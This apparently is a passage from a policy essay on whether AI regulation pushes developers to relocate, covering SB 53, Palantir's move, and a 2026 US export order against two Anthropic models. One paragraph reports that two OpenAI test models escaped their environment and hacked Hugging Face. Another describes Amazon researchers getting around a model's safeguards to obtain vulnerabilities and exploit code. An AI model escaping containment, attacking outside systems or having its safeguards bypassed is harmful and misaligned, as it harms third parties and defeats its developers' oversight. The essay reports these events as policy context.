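The closest AI parallel to BASF's cancelled potatoes is a product that a company launches elsewhere but not in Europe. In July 2024, Meta said the EU would not get its next Llama models that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its main concern was data protection law rather than the AI Act, because data protection law limited its use of Europeans' posts for training.

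Meta and BASF both gave up European customers, but BASF also ended the research behind its potatoes. Meta was developing its models for the whole world, so it could leave out the EU and continue the same work. It could also reverse its decision quickly if the rules changed, whereas BASF would have had to restart a breeding programme. When a company withholds a launch, European users go without the product, but this is weak evidence that research will move abroad.

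### California since SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so Encina's forecast that companies would leave because of the bill was never tested. He signed the milder SB 53 a year later. No frontier developer is known to have moved its research out of California since then, and at least one has expanded there.

In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed the law, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) leased another 105,000 square feet of offices in Palo Alto. The Real Deal (2025) reported that xAI was trying to fill more than 250 jobs. By March 2026 the company had taken more space in the same complex, according to Hoodline's *Musk Gobbles Up Palo Alto Offices In Big AI Land Grab* (2026).

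xAI was among the developers most likely to leave California. Musk had publicly fallen out with the state, and several of his other companies already had headquarters in Texas. In July 2024 he announced that his social media company X and his rocket company SpaceX would move their headquarters there too. He was objecting to a new California law on what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity, not to technology regulation. Clough and Grush (2024), in *Musk is moving SpaceX and X to Texas*, called the move "likely symbolic".

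Three weeks later, X told its San Francisco staff they would move to San Jose and Palo Alto, both in California. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the message did not mention Texas. Musk's companies kept renting space in the Bay Area, and CoStar News' *Deals show Elon Musk is still expanding in California despite high-profile exit* (2025) reported new leases for xAI and his brain-implant company, Neuralink.

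Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, did something similar with a smaller company. In December 2025 he changed the address of Dynatomics, a start-up that uses AI to design aircraft, to a suburb of Dallas. At about the same time he leased 73,400 square feet for research and development in Palo Alto, according to The Real Deal (2026). Anyone counting changes of address would record a departure from California, although the engineers were apparently going to work there.

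These leases are better evidence than a company's statements, because a company that expects to leave has little reason to rent more offices. But SB 53's reporting duties cost a company the size of xAI very little, and they took effect only in January 2026. AI companies are also growing so fast that they could expand in California while putting a rising share of their new jobs elsewhere. Leases in one city would not show that.

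### Companies that asked for stricter rules

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's AI law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law. The request followed an accident in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the accident. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

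Anthropic went further in a letter to Newsom dated 15 October. It proposed that independent evaluators report dangerous models to the state's attorney general, who could then ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophe. The pause could cover release, internal use and further development. Anthropic also wanted outside auditors to work inside the leading companies. OpenAI's letter five days later supported the auditors but not the court orders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*.

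Anthropic's proposal would require the state to persuade a court that a model was dangerous, so it is not an affirmative safety rule. It is still much stricter than SB 53, and it covers internal use and further development, so a company could not avoid it by delaying a launch.

A company planning to leave California would gain little by asking for tougher Californian rules. But these letters are no more binding than Altman's 2023 remark. A large developer might support a rule because it can afford to comply more easily than its competitors, or because it hopes to influence a law it expects to pass anyway. OpenAI asked for a narrow definition of the incidents developers would have to watch for, and did not endorse the measure that could have stopped its work.

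### Threats that may have worked without a move

A threat to leave can influence officials even if the company stays. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed their plan to restructure the company, which began as a non-profit. A $19 billion funding deal was at risk. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move.

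California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, decided not to oppose the restructuring after Altman promised to stay in the state. In return, Bonta also secured agreement to a plan that left the non-profit in control of the new company, as recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It is hard to tell how much the talk of leaving influenced him. The dispute was about corporate structure and charitable assets, but it suggests that companies have reason to mention relocation even when they would rather stay.

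Technology companies also warned that they might invest elsewhere if Newsom signed a bill restricting children's access to companion chatbots. He vetoed it in October 2025. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) attributed the veto to fear that companies would leave, although the line it quoted from his veto message was about preparing young people for a world full of AI. But only weeks earlier he had signed SB 53, which the industry also disliked.

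### Palantir's move from Denver to Miami

Palantir is the clearest recent case of a technology company moving its headquarters out of a state with a contested AI law. It sells data analysis software to governments and companies and is not a frontier AI developer. In February 2026, it announced in a one-sentence post on X that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

Colorado's 2024 law was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating against people in important decisions, such as hiring and healthcare. It did not deal with catastrophic risks, and it had not taken effect when Palantir left. Palantir described the law in its securities filings as a possible burden on its business, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026).

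Companies use these filings to warn investors about almost anything that might go wrong, so a risk mentioned there does not explain a move. Palantir's annual report, published on the day of the announcement, also described protests at its offices as a risk. Activists in Denver had repeatedly demonstrated against its work for the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military. Palantir did not answer when the Miami Herald asked why it had moved, according to the newspaper's article *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm*.

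Palantir had also moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020, after similar protests and four years before Colorado passed its AI law. At the time, its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained about the culture of Silicon Valley's engineers. Both moves followed protests, so Palantir may have had the same reason for each.

There is no evidence that Palantir moved any research. Its new headquarters was in a shared office building in Aventura, north of Miami, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had not heard about the move in advance and asked whether it would affect local jobs. He believed that as many as 600 people in the state worked for Palantir directly or indirectly, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. Palantir did not say how many of them would go to Florida or whether it would keep its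 Denver offices.

Business leaders in Colorado nevertheless treated Palantir as part of a wider exodus. A chamber of commerce report linked 98 companies to jobs the state had lost since 2019. That figure included companies that had considered Colorado but chosen somewhere else, and the period began five years before the AI law. Brianna Titone, a state representative who co-sponsored the law, called the threats to relocate "a scare tactic". Polis said far more companies were arriving than leaving, though he too preferred a national standard to state AI laws.

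Musk's xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. By May the legislature was considering a narrower replacement. If a company can get a law weakened or struck down, it has less reason to pay for a move.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Anthropic had two serious disputes with the US government in 2026, and foreign governments saw each as a chance to attract the company. The first began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a "supply chain risk", which limited how military suppliers could work with it. The government was thus pressing Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions.

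British officials drew up proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and take a second stock market listing, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. In April Anthropic announced a London office with room for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city at the time. The listing looked much less likely, and PYMNTS reported that one person familiar with the discussions called it aspirational.

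Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House thought Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might have hastened its expansion in London. But she said the company would probably have expanded there within a few years anyway because of Britain's taxes and skilled workers (Shehadi 2026, *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*). Anthropic was adding staff abroad while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco.

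OpenAI abandoned a large data centre project in north-east England because of high energy costs and concerns about future copyright law, but in the same month it signalled that it would more than double its British workforce. A company may still want to employ researchers in a country whose rules discourage it from building data centres there.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

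The second dispute stopped Anthropic from selling its best models. On 9 June 2026 the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in software.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

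The government was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier developers from releasing new models. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

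The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

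### Austria's proposal and the doubts about it

European politicians were alarmed that a decision in Washington could cut off their hospitals, companies and researchers overnight. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the episode showed the need for "Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Most of the proposals that followed were for Europe to build more data centres and support its own developers, especially Mistral.

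Austria wanted to bring in an American developer instead. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the EU to explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in Europe in a letter to Virkkunen released on 28 June. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported that he offered legal certainty, capital and access to the European market. Pröll thought that Anthropic's concern for safety would suit Europe, and wrote that the company would be "set free" there rather than constrained.

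He did not explain how it would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) pointed out that he could have meant a subsidiary, a shareholding, or an arrangement to store data in Europe. These would have had very different effects. A sales subsidiary, for example, would not have brought research to Europe or protected European users from the order.

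In *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, The Decoder called Austria's proposal unrealistic. It described Anthropic as deeply patriotic and expected President Trump to retaliate if the company tried to leave the United States. It said Europe had some leverage because American developers need European revenue to help pay for their data centres, but had too little computing power to replace what Anthropic used in the United States.

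Pröll expected scepticism. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The US government lifted the order two days after Austria released the letter.

### What Anthropic did instead of moving

Anthropic negotiated and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

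The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, assign staff to help test them and set aside computing power for government research, and it did not mention moving.

Anthropic had other reasons to seek a settlement. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off at any time.

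Unlike a safety rule, the order restricted who could use two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train new models and sell its older ones. But the order resembled an affirmative safety rule in that Anthropic had to satisfy officials about its safeguards before it could sell the two models again. Anthropic responded by improving the safeguards and supplying evidence. It supported the government's power to block models but objected to this order, partly because there was no published standard to meet.

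Moving to Vienna would not have freed Anthropic from the order. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted the order, it said a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. So while the order was in force, Anthropic would have needed the government's permission to send the models to a European data centre. This supports Redwood Research's view that the United States can act quickly to keep AI from leaving, at least when the president wants to.

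The dispute lasted 18 days, however, which was too little time to move a frontier AI company. So Anthropic's decision to stay does not show how it would have responded to an order that lasted for years. The order may also have made developers more inclined to put their next sites abroad while they still can.
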